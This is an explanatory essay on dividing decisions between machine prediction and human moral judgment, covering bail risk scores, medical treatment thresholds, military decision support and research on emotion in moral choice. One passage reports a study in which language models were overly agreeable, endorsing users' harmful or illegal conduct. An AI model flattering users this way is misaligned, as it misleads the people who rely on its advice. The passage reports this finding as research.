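# Machine Prediction and Human Moral Judgment in Shared Decisions

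## Prediction, judgment and decision support

Courts, hospitals, armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly split hard decisions between a machine and a person. The machine estimates something that nobody involved knows for certain, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, whether a mass on a scan is malignant, or whether a building holds fighters or families. A judge, doctor or officer then decides what to do. This kind of software is a decision-support system, which gives a person information, predictions or recommendations but leaves them the decision. A human-machine team is one or more people and a machine whose combined work produces a decision.

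Sharing decisions between people and machines rests on the claim that machines predict better than people, but people must keep the judgments that feeling and morality shape. Brenner (2025) makes a recent version of this claim about strategy and intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*. He argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasting, but that nobody can rely on it for judgment.

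Prediction and judgment have more specific meanings here than in everyday speech. Prediction means using available information to estimate something unknown. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) point out in *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI* that the unknown can be in the present as well as the future, so a program that labels a tumour is predicting just as a weather model is. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters, and so what to do given a prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, call it "the specification of payoffs", where a payoff is the value, good or bad, that a decision-maker puts on an outcome. People who guess well what will happen are often said to have good judgment, but under these definitions they are good at prediction.

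Many judgments have little to do with morality. A bank that cannot tell whether a card payment is fraudulent has to decide how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or to pay a thief, and those are mostly commercial questions. Moral judgment is judgment about what is right, fair or owed to someone. Affect is feeling, from a passing sense of good or bad to full emotions such as fear, anger or compassion. People have long disagreed about whether affect helps or harms moral judgment, and the question matters more in practice now that machines with no evident feelings are spreading.

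### One bail decision, taken apart

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a statistical tool that outputs only scores and was developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation in 2013.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors that the assessment uses as *data*: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, three kinds of prior conviction, any prior jail or prison sentence, and any missed court dates, with recent and older ones counted separately. The assessment does not use information about his job or family.

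The tool makes its *prediction* from these factors. It gives each factor a fixed number of points and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. Suppose the man scores 2 for failing to appear and 4 for a new arrest. According to Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, a reference card for the local courts, people with those scores are 89% likely to appear and 78% likely to stay free of arrest. The second figure concerns arrests, which are an imperfect stand-in for crimes because some offences lead to no arrest and some people are arrested without having committed an offence.

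About 22 in 100 people with his score will face a new arrest before trial. Deciding whether that is high enough to jail all 100 requires judgment, because the answer depends on how bad each possible outcome is, which the percentages don't measure.

| | He would have offended | He would not have offended |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | A crime that detention would have prevented | No crime, and he keeps his liberty |
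| **Detain** | A crime prevented, at the price of his time in jail | A wrongful detention |

Detention averts more harm than it inflicts only if *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance that the defendant commits a crime which jail would have prevented, *H* is the harm of that crime and *D* is the harm of the jail time. This means that *p* must exceed *D*/*H*. The machine estimates *p*, but somebody has to decide how large the harm of the jail time is relative to the harm of the crime.

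In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure how bad detention is compared with crime. They asked people to imagine being both detainee and crime victim, and to say, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers varied little by race, gender, class, or whether the respondent had been in jail or been a victim of crime. On those values, *D* equals *H* for a month's detention to prevent an aggravated assault, so a court would need to be certain of the assault to break even. On one widely used risk tool, even the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty such people for a month to expect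 to prevent one violent offence.

A different judge might think a month in jail only a fiftieth as bad as an assault. The threshold then falls to 2%, and this judge detains all forty, although the two judges agree entirely about the prediction. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that American practice is closer to the second judge's, because officials quietly count a detainee's suffering for less than a victim's. Imagined jail time is a rough measure, and their calculations leave out the harm to families and the expense to public budgets on both sides, but a gap of forty to one leaves a good deal of room for error.

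Some people would refuse to weigh the payoffs at all, because they believe the state may never lock up a responsible adult solely for what that person might do next. The US Supreme Court has long held otherwise, but the objection matters for the definitions because moral judgment can limit what anyone may do to a person, and such a limit is hard to represent in a table of payoffs.

The next step is the *action*. In Boone County, the man's two scores correspond to the middle of three release levels, which includes court-date reminders and a check-in at least twice a month. The judge may order something else.

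The last element is *feedback*, the record of what happened, from which both the tool's developers and the judge might learn. In bail decisions, only one of the two mistakes in the table leaves evidence. If the court releases the man and he commits a burglary, it can find out, but if it jails him when he would have done nothing, nobody will ever know. A court that looks only at its visible errors will therefore drift towards detaining more people.

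Goldfarb and Lindsay break military decisions into the same parts (data, prediction, judgment and action), and the results become new data. They match these parts to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a cycle officers already know.

### What the machine puts out, and what the person does

The simplest output a decision-support system can offer is a score, such as "4 out of 6". A recommendation also names an action. The Boone County card converts scores into recommendations using a grid with the two scores along its edges and a release level in most of its cells. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells each jurisdiction to draw up its own grid from the "shared values and priorities" of local policymakers and residents, so the release levels do not come from the statistics. A recommendation therefore contains a judgment that people made in advance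 for all cases. The same guidance bars any grid from recommending detention, and it warns against colouring the high-score cells orange or red, since that could alarm judges needlessly about people who mostly succeed on release. In Boone County, even the worst appearance score, which corresponds to a 60% likelihood of appearing, leads to release with weekly check-ins.

Language models can offer an argument in words: a recommendation with its reasons, which the person can question and which can answer back.

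People's roles differ too. Some people make the decision with a machine's advice, like a bail judge who treats a score as one consideration among several, or a driver whose car beeps at something in the blind spot, an example from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Others only accept or reject a choice the machine has prepared, as when Gmail drafts three possible replies to a message and waits for the user to send one. Supervisors are less involved still, watching a system that acts by itself and stepping in when something goes wrong. The mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks, described in a Georgia Tech news item on Goldfarb and Lindsay's later work, need little human attention unless a road closes or an obstacle appears.

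Job titles are a poor guide to a person's actual role. A judge who has full legal discretion but follows the grid every time is approving its recommendations, whatever role the statute assigns. Departing from the machine's recommendation is an override, and the rate of overrides gives only a first hint of the actual role. A judge who rarely overrides may agree with the grid after hard thought, or may have slipped into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

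### Why statistical methods predict well

A risk score is crude compared with a judge's knowledge of a case, but it still predicts well for three reasons. First, it is based on a very large number of cases. Agrawal and colleagues describe the training data for a burglar alarm as a giant spreadsheet in which each row is one past alarm, with the time, the place, the sensor readings and whether there was an intruder. No guard has seen that many alarms. Second, it is consistent. The PSA gives a missed court date the same points on Monday morning or Friday afternoon, whether the defendant is polite or sullen. Third, developers can compare thousands of predictions with what happened and adjust the weights.

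People also learn from their mistakes, in settings that allow it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools, one known for documenting the errors of intuition and the other for admiring the intuition of experts such as firefighters. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition should be trusted only when the setting is predictable and the expert has had a real chance to learn its regularities. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Judges have trouble learning from bail decisions because they can't see what the defendants they detained would have done if released.

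Machine prediction also depends on regularities. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that biased data skew a model's predictions, that a model is of little use in situations absent from its data, and that an adversary who tampers with the data can make the output worse than useless. Statistical prediction works best when new cases resemble past cases whose outcomes were recorded.

### When machines began to give reasons

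Much of the theory on this division of labour was written with models that produce scores in mind. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) explicitly assume that only humans can judge, reasoning that AI at the time had no way to work out what a person values, except in rudimentary experiments in closed settings.

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose, challenge that assumption. Given the file of the man in Boone County, such a model can estimate his chance of returning to court, weigh the likely loss of his job against the risk to his neighbours, recommend release with weekly check-ins and explain why. Weighing the job against the risk is judgment in the economists' sense, regardless of what happens inside the system. The Boone County card shows the percentages along its edges and the county's choices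 in its cells, so a judge can accept the percentages and disagree with the choices. Prediction and judgment are much harder to separate in the model's answer because both appear in the same paragraph of fluent prose.

People already ask for this kind of help in their private lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations with its chatbot, users wanted a view on what to do next. According to OpenAI figures reported by Newsday in 2026, casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection made up 9% of ChatGPT messages, more than double the share in August 2024. Some users treat AI as a moral authority. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) links asking AI for moral advice partly to that perception, and reports that religious commitment may strengthen the appeal rather than protect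 against it.

Language models can give moral advice, but they don't always give it well. A study in *Science*, summarised by Stanford (2026), found that they were too agreeable about interpersonal dilemmas and often endorsed a user's choices even when the user described harmful or illegal conduct. Risk scores have other faults, but they don't flatter the judges who use them. Developers can work on this tendency in language models, and Anthropic reports that it used its own findings on excessive validation in training later models.

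### Four views, and where they part

Four positions on the division of labour recur in the literature.

- Machines should predict and people should judge, because cheaper predictions leave open what matters and make a good answer to that question more valuable.
- Moral decisions need human feeling, because a decision-maker who feels nothing will miss part of what is at stake for the people affected.
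- Machines should take on more of the judgment, because people judge inconsistently and with prejudice, and machines can now weigh moral considerations well enough to help.
- Prediction and judgment cannot be separated, because choosing what to predict, from which data and with which errors, already involves values.

The last of these challenges the vocabulary that the others share. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a burglar alarm. Cameras throughout a house would make the alarm far more accurate, but some households would rather have false alarms than cameras, so a judgment about privacy determines which prediction machine gets built. The economists treat prediction and judgment as two tasks that influence each other. A critic can reply that if values shape the prediction, the person who receives it is not the only one judging.

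In the bail case, compassion may help a judge understand how a month in jail would harm a man of 24, while anger at the charge may lead the same judge to discount that harm. People disagree about whether emotion improves moral decisions overall, and whether anyone can keep its useful effects without the harmful ones.

Asking whether machines can judge raises two questions: whether a system can weigh outcomes as well as a competent person does, and whether it has the standing to decide. Jon Lindsay, Goldfarb's co-author, left the first open in the Georgia Tech item in 2022, asking when judgment would be automated and whether parts of it never could be. On the second, a machine might weigh liberty against safety flawlessly and still have no right to decide who goes to jail, and it is not obvious that better models would give it that right.

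Three of the four views give people an important part in the decision, but that part is worth little if they stop thinking once they receive advice. The economists' own model, in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), implies that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), an experiment with language models, found that participants readily acted on a chatbot's advice about personal issues but ended up no better off than people who had only chatted with it.

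## The view that machines should predict and people should judge

The economic argument for this view is that cheaper prediction raises demand for judgment. Economists call two goods complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Butter is a complement of bread, because when bread gets cheaper people buy more of it and want more butter to put on it. Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this comparison to statistical prediction and judgment. When predictions get cheaper, an organisation will make more of them, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one.

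This claim is about the value of good judgment, which may be in greater demand even if most people are rather bad at it. The machine here still outputs only a score or a label.

### The economists' model

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a safe action, whose payoff she knows, and a risky one. She doesn't know which of two states the world is in, and prediction tells her. She also doesn't know whether the risky action would turn out better or worse than the safe one in either state until she has thought about it. They call this thinking judgment. It takes time, and each attempt has only some chance of giving her an answer.

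A patient who learns that a mass is malignant, but has no idea whether surgery would be better or worse for her than leaving it alone, will do whatever she would have done without the prediction. Judgment without a prediction helps a little, because if she works out that the risky action is better in both states, she can take it without knowing which state she is in. If the chance of its being better in any one state is *v*, the chance of its being better in both is *v*². With a prediction, she needs it to be better only in the state the machine has identified, which has probability *v*. If *v* is one half, and thinking takes no time or effort, prediction doubles how often her judgment leads her to the better payoff, from a quarter of the time to half.

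When thinking takes time, the result depends on how quickly people judge. The economists prove that a small gain in the speed of judgment is worth more to someone with predictions than to someone without them when judgment is slow, and less when it is quick. A quick thinker without predictions works through both states and so benefits from extra speed twice, while a thinker with a prediction has only one state to consider. This seems to conflict with their introduction, where they call prediction and judgment complements "as long as judgment isn't too difficult". Both statements can be true if nobody attempts the hardest judgments even with a prediction, so that the two are complements only when judgment is moderately difficult.

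In their 2018 paper on prediction and judgment, Agrawal and colleagues say that better prediction makes some kinds of judgment more valuable and others less valuable, so "not all human judgment will be a complement to AI". People who cite the theory in favour of human judgment tend to omit this.

### Two treatments and one threshold

A small medical example shows how the same predictor can make one judgment more valuable and another nearly worthless. It needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. If *p* is the chance that a patient is ill, a doctor should treat when

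*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm,

where the benefit goes to patients who are ill and the harm falls on those who are healthy. Rearranged, the rule tells the doctor to treat when *p* exceeds harm ÷ (benefit + harm). The bail threshold of *D*/*H* is a case of the same rule, with *H* − *D* as the benefit and *D* as the harm.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill. A predictor marks 30 of the 100 as high-risk, and 16 of those 30 are ill, so a high-risk patient has a 53% chance of being ill. Of the other 70 patients, 4 are ill, so a patient in that group has about a 6% chance.

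The first example is an operation that prolongs life but takes away the patient's voice. If the patient is ill, the operation is worth +9 to the half of patients who would accept that trade and −11 to the other half, who would hate it. If the surgeon finds no disease, she stops, and the patient loses 1.

- Without knowing a patient's values, the surgeon expects an average of −1 from operating on someone who is ill and −1 from operating on someone who is healthy. She operates on nobody and scores 0, and the predictor doesn't change that.
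- If she asks patients what they want but has no predictor, she operates on the 50 who would accept the bargain. Ten of them are ill and 40 are healthy, so she scores 10 × 9 − 40 × 1 = 50.
- If she asks and also has the predictor, she operates only on the 15 high-risk patients who would accept. Eight are ill and 7 are healthy, which gives 8 × 9 − 7 × 1 = 65. The low-risk patients fall below the threshold of 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%, so she leaves them alone.

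Suppose the treatment is a course of tablets. Every ill patient gains 9 from taking it. Healthy patients who take it are tired for some weeks, and the hospital hasn't decided how much that matters. It thinks it is equally likely to put the harm at 0.3 or at 4 after reflection.

- Without a predictor and without reflecting, the hospital uses the average harm of 2.15. Treating everyone yields 20 × 9 − 80 × 2.15 = 8, slightly better than treating no one.
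- If it reflects and settles on 0.3, it treats everyone and scores 180 − 24 = 156. If it settles on 4, treating everyone would lose 140, so it treats no one and scores 0. The average is 78, and reflection has gained it 70.
- With the predictor but without reflecting, it treats the 30 high-risk patients and scores 16 × 9 − 14 × 2.15 = 113.9.
- With both, a harm of 0.3 again leads it to treat everyone, for 156. A harm of 4 leads it to treat only the high-risk group, for 144 − 56 = 88. The average is 122, and reflection has gained it 8.1.

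| | Operation, no predictor | Operation, with predictor | Tablets, no predictor | Tablets, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without judgment | 0 | 0 | 8 | 113.9 |
| Score with judgment | 50 | 65 | 78 | 122 |
| Value of judgment | 50 | 65 | 70 | 8.1 |

The thresholds explain the difference. For the tablets, a harm of 0.3 means treating anyone whose chance of illness is above 3%, and a harm of 4 means treating anyone above 31%. Without the predictor, every patient has a 20% chance, so the lower harm value leads to treating all 100 patients and the higher one to treating none. The predictor separates the patients into a high-risk group, at 53%, and a low-risk group, at 6%. Both harm values then lead to treating the high-risk group, and the decisions differ only for the low-risk group, where little is at stake.

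With a perfect predictor, the hospital would give tablets to exactly the 20 patients who are ill, so how bad it considers tiring a healthy person would no longer matter. For the operation, a perfect predictor would raise the value of judgment to 90, because no amount of information about the disease reveals whether this patient would rather keep her voice. As prediction improves and mistakes become rarer, judgments about how bad a mistake would be matter less, while judgments about what to do when the facts are clear matter more.

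Moral decisions usually involve both prediction and judgment. A judge with a perfect forecast would no longer need to weigh the harm of jailing someone who would have committed no crime. She would still need to decide whether preventing a burglary justifies a month in jail, and whether the state may jail anyone for a crime he has not yet committed.

The theory also leaves open who should supply the judgment. Discussing radiology, Agrawal and colleagues quote a machine report that gives a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. The decision about whether a biopsy is worthwhile might fall to the radiologist, a doctor later in the process who knows the patient, or someone in a new job that merges radiology with pathology. So the people who used to supply the predictions can lose their work even if judgment becomes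 more valuable.

### The extension to war

Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, an international relations scholar who served as a naval intelligence officer, apply the argument to armed forces. They ask how good the data are for any military task and how clearly anyone can say what the task is for, and they set out the answers in a four-cell table.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
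| **Clear judgment** | Automate, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | Combine people and machines, as in intelligence and planning | Rely on people, as in strategy and command |

The cell with clear judgment and sparse data is the most dangerous. A commander who knows exactly what he wants destroyed has strong reason to automate, and a machine with poor data will then quickly fire on large numbers of the wrong people. Where data are plentiful but judgment is difficult, the authors recommend decision support but warn that it takes a lot of labour. People have to guide and audit the system, and notice when the mission has changed so much that earlier data no longer apply.

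Business is usually an easier setting for AI than war. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives Amazon, Uber and FedEx as examples of firms that gained from AI because they invested in data and chose deliberately what to predict. Commerce also has stable institutions. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points to currencies, contracts and courts, none of which constrains an enemy in wartime. He made the same case at length in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). If he is right, a system's success in a warehouse is weak evidence that the same software would succeed in a war.

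Goldfarb and Lindsay expect military organisations to grow more complex, and they base this partly on history. Engines and artillery mechanised action, and digital sensors and networks later automated much of observation. Each step, they argue, created work elsewhere. Guided weapons, for example, let smaller forces do more damage, but those forces then needed more elaborate command systems to decide where the weapons should go. AI now automates part of interpretation, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the load to shift onto judgment.

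Much of that load would fall on junior people. General Charles Krulak of the US Marines wrote in 1999 of the "strategic corporal", whose conduct at a checkpoint can affect a whole campaign. A corporal with a prediction system must also assess whether its data are reliable, work out how its output serves the mission, and sometimes reprogram it under fire. More units, agencies and allies also share the same systems, each with its own priorities, and more of them can block a decision. Politicians get drawn into tactics and soldiers into politics until, the authors argue, responsibility is spread so widely that no one in particular holds it.

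Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to exploit all this by tampering with data, adopting tactics that the training data don't contain, and spreading disinformation. They also expect adversaries to attack judgment itself, by trying to split alliances or presenting targets that are morally painful to strike. When a force is very good at solving one problem, its enemy has a reason to present it with a different one. Wars fought this way could drag on, contrary to the common fear that AI will make them fast.

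In a 2024 paper, Lindsay adds a mechanism. When an army sends machines to fight, its enemy can't tell whether it is strong or may simply be unwilling to lose soldiers. The enemy can test this by killing civilians and seeing how the other side responds. Lindsay cites research showing that militants attacked by drones tend to carry out more attacks on civilians.

The point about adversaries is persuasive, but it supports human judgment less directly than it seems to. If machines made the value judgments, enemies would attack those instead. People have an advantage only if they detect changes in the problem sooner than machines do, which the theory assumes more than it demonstrates. Goldfarb and Lindsay's longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), argues that AI will make people more important in war, but a passage from it quoted by OODA Loop calls the overall effect of easier prediction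 on decision-making "indeterminate". Organisations will make more predictions but won't necessarily perform better.

Basuchoudhary (2024), in *AI and Warfare*, takes a rational-choice approach, in which people pick the best option their means allow. It assumes that machines are good at prediction but not at judgment, and that judgment is a normal good, meaning something people want more of as they grow richer. Cheap prediction saves an army money and staff time, and if the second assumption holds, some of those savings will go into more judgment, perhaps as extra legal advisers or longer arguments before a strike. But that assumption alone doesn't establish that armies will deliberate more, because cheap prediction also makes deliberation expensive by comparison, and an army in a hurry may do less of it. The balance between these effects probably differs between a planning staff with a month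 to prepare and an air-defence crew with twenty seconds.

### Lindsay's restatement in 2026

By March 2026 American forces were using a language model to help select targets in their attack on Iran, and Lindsay argued that the need for human judgment was as great as before. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), he distinguishes automated weapons, which can to some extent select or engage targets themselves, from decision-support systems. He thinks decision support is now central to most modern militaries, though public debate concentrates on the weapons. He also thinks these systems work only as well as the organisation around them, and the American one took decades to build. Faster reconnaissance and strikes also give that organisation far more information to process.

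His description of the software does not fit the original theory well. The Maven system identifies possible targets from satellite and other intelligence, which is prediction. Anthropic's Claude then helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. Ranking one target above another means treating it as more important, which is judgment in the economists' terms. Even if officers approve every target on the list, some of that judgment comes from the software.

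In his 2024 paper, Lindsay placed the limit on AI at a higher level of decision. He wrote that the "pinnacle of judgment" is deciding what is worth killing and dying for, and that AI cannot make that decision even if it helps to evaluate scenarios. But smaller decisions have a similar structure. An article in War on the Rocks describes leaders in the field and at headquarters as facing the same trade-off between a military objective and the lives lost and money spent to achieve it, and treats that trade-off as an ethical judgment as well as a military one. A planner who ranks a bridge above a barracks decides part of what is worth killing for. Reserving the highest decision for people therefore protects human judgment less than it seems to if a machine has helped to make many of the smaller ones.

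### Judgment written in advance

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that if people can define beforehand exactly when to take which action, one judgment can govern a great many cases, and a machine can apply it with nobody present. They expect this to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation, whereas judgments that depend on local detail move decisions down to the corporal. The release grid in Boone County works in the first way, and the decision about the tablets could too. A committee could decide once how much weeks of tiredness matter, and software could then apply the threshold to every patient. This would not work for the operation, because someone has to ask each patient.

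Judgment becomes more valuable when a committee's single decision applies to thousands of patients, so the economists' conclusion still holds. But far fewer people may end up exercising judgment. The theory is about the value of judgment, not how much judgment people exercise, so it is not evidence that doctors or officers will keep their discretion.

Agrawal and colleagues go further and question the common belief that people will keep the most complex tasks. They speculate that machines will handle frequent situations, because experience has shown what to do in them, and also very rare ones, because nobody knows a better response than a default rule that a programmer can write down. People would keep the situations in between, which are too unusual to have a settled answer but common enough to be worth thinking about. If so, machines could end up handling the strangest cases, where one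 might most want a person.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports growing agreement in debates on military AI that people may exercise the required human judgment before they deploy a system. This position could allow even lethal autonomous weapons. An official who approves the rules in an office could then claim to have judged every strike that follows.

Critics answer that no rule can anticipate everything that matters. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people need experience and practical wisdom to interpret the military's many rules correctly. It refers to the "naked soldier" cases from the ethics of war, in which a soldier has in his sights an enemy who is bathing or otherwise off guard. The law lets him shoot, but some soldiers don't. The paper also argues that people can use this kind of judgment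 to sense when not to rely on a machine, even if they can't see how it works.

These cases show that rules written in advance leave something out. They are weaker evidence that a person deciding in the moment will supply what is missing, particularly if that person is approving targets quickly from coordinates and can't see the target as the rifleman could see the man washing.

### Judgment learned from past choices

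Given enough examples, a machine can estimate what a competent person would choose. This weakens the economists' assumption that working out payoffs "is not a prediction problem", which looked safer when a programmer had to state a machine's goals explicitly. *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, The Strategy Bridge's review of the economists' book, gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers ask what a human driver would do if a truck pulled out in front. The car learns how to trade a passenger's safety against a cyclist's from the drivers it has observed, without anyone writing down a rule. Some researchers want to apply the same idea to patients who can no longer speak, by predicting what they would have wanted.

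Agrawal and colleagues recognize that as better prediction brings people into new decisions, programmers could study a record of their choices and automate them. Human judgment would then complement the machine only until enough examples had been collected.

Several things limit what a machine can learn from people's choices. The review points out that data on people driving electric cars reveal little about soldiers driving tanks. Choices are also hard to interpret. A judge who detains a defendant may think he has a 40% chance of offending and detain anyone above 30%, or think he has a 10% chance and detain anyone above 5%. Her decision is the same in both cases, so a machine that copies her decisions can't separate her values from her mistaken beliefs, and it may reproduce an overestimate of risk as if it were a principle. Even a perfect copy would only reproduce what judges have done,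 and a court may have good reasons to want something better. Choosing which people the machine learns from is also a judgment, one of several that can go unnoticed in an apparently neutral prediction.

People's share of these decisions may not be permanent. An article in War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that the brain is "made of meat" and that military researchers should assume human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI. This is an assumption for setting research budgets, not a finding, and the economists' view that only humans can judge was also an assumption.

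Language models already weigh outcomes without anyone specifying the payoffs. *The Prompt War* (2025) examined which considerations drive a model's decisions about military intervention. The probability of victory and domestic support mattered most. Military, economic and humanitarian costs mattered less, and among the costs the model gave most weight to international condemnation. A government that followed the model's advice would put victory and domestic support ahead of humanitarian costs, possibly without any minister having argued for that order.

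## The view that moral decisions need human feeling

Some critics think that a decision-maker unable to fear, grieve or care lacks something that moral decisions require, whatever its priorities. A minister who disliked the priorities of the model in *The Prompt War* could ask for one that gave more weight to humanitarian harm, but these critics would object to that model too.

The view that moral decisions need human feeling combines three claims, and each needs its own support. The first is that people rely on feeling when they decide, and decide badly without it. The second is that someone who cannot fear or grieve does not grasp what is at stake. The third is that compassion, mercy and reluctance to kill stop people from doing harm that the rules allow. Most critics who hold this view had scoring systems or automated weapons in mind. Language models are a harder case, because they can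 write convincingly about grief whether or not they feel any.

### How people use feeling to decide

The neurologist Antonio Damasio based his somatic-marker hypothesis on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they often chose against their own interests. To explain this, he proposed in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that when a choice turns out badly, the brain links the resulting bad feeling to that option. On this account, when a similar option comes up later, some of the feeling returns before the person chooses, often with a bodily sign such as sweating. A negative marker, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) compare to an "alarm bell" in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, can work whether or not the person notices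 it.

The group tested the idea with a card game. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards from four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Two decks pay $100 a card and the other two pay $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Over ten cards, the penalties total $1,250 in a $100 deck and $250 in a $50 deck. Players therefore lose $250 overall on ten cards from the decks that look generous and gain $250 on ten from the others.

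*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reported the best-known results. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, in the seconds before each choice. Before healthy players could say which decks were bad, they began to react when about to draw from those decks and began to avoid them. On average they had a hunch by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. Patients with the brain damage never developed the reaction, and several kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

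Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the healthy players had known so little. They had 40 students play the game, and gave half the original open questions and the other half a detailed questionnaire. In the second group, nearly every student who was choosing well could also say which decks were better, and the students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Bechara and colleagues replied that markers need not be unconscious, and that the critics still had to explain why some patients knew the right answer but chose the wrong one.

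Those patients may instead have played badly because people with this damage find it hard to reverse a preference. The bad decks pay well at first, so players come to prefer them and then have to switch. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) describes an experiment in which Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well. The patients then played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues answer that the signal to stop is emotional, but this makes the theory hard to refute, since any failure to change course can count as a missing marker.

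The skin measurements have not settled the dispute. In Wright and Rakow's two experiments, with 36 people each, reactions before a choice did not reliably predict good choices. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, cite a meta-analysis that found a small to moderate link, but argue that many studies confused differences between people with changes within one person. When they reanalysed data from 49 players, a reaction that was strong by a player's own standards raised the odds of choosing a risky deck by 14%, mostly in the first 30 cards. A warning should lower those odds. They suggest that the reaction becomes a warning later in the game, but the sample was too small to establish that.

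The patients are still better evidence than the sweating that emotion matters to choice. But Bechara and colleagues concede that such patients beat healthy people at some tasks, and a game about money is weak evidence about morality. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, provide more direct evidence. They studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour, and unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. The sample is very small, but the contrast suggests that children may need feeling to learn morality, while adults injured after learning it can still state moral rules. A language model learns its moral vocabulary from text, which is not how any child learns it, so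 the finding doesn't easily apply to language models.

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) proposed that people usually reach a moral judgment by quick intuition and construct the reasoning afterwards. On his account, argument matters mainly when one person's reasons change another's intuitions. Sommers, introducing an interview with Haidt, gives the example of someone who opposes gay marriage, loses each supporting argument, and ends by insisting that it is "just wrong". In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine replies that reasoning can interrupt an intuition, and that some intuitions come from earlier reasoning that has become automatic. For example, a judge who feels uneasy about a weak confession may be relying on an argument she worked through twenty years ago.

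The psychologist Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger part. Most people would divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although each act trades one life for five. In a 2001 brain-scanning study, Greene and his colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered dilemmas like the footbridge. His dual-process account holds that a fast emotional response inclines people against pushing, slower reasoning about the number of lives inclines them towards it, and either can determine their judgment. Koenigs and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that patients with ventromedial damage were unusually willing to approve such acts. Feeling therefore seems to change people's answers. Whether it improves them depends on whether one ought to push the man, and Greene thinks people often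 trust the emotional response too much.

Paul Slovic found that concern fades as the number of victims grows. In an experiment he published with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in 2007, people gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43. The donors evidently relied on feeling to decide how much to give, and it led them to give less when they knew that more people needed help, which few people would defend as a principle.

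### Grasping what is at stake

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but she still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Her reaction and others troubled him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, which is calculation that anyone can program if they can state the rules, from choosing, which requires judgment. He thought people acquire this judgment by living a human life, with a body that falls ill, parents who die and other people who depend on them.

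Weizenbaum would consider much of what the economists call judgment to be mere deciding, because a program can apply the payoffs once someone has set them. He granted that a computer might reach the correct verdict in some court cases, but he thought nobody should let it try, because it would do so on grounds that no person ought to accept.

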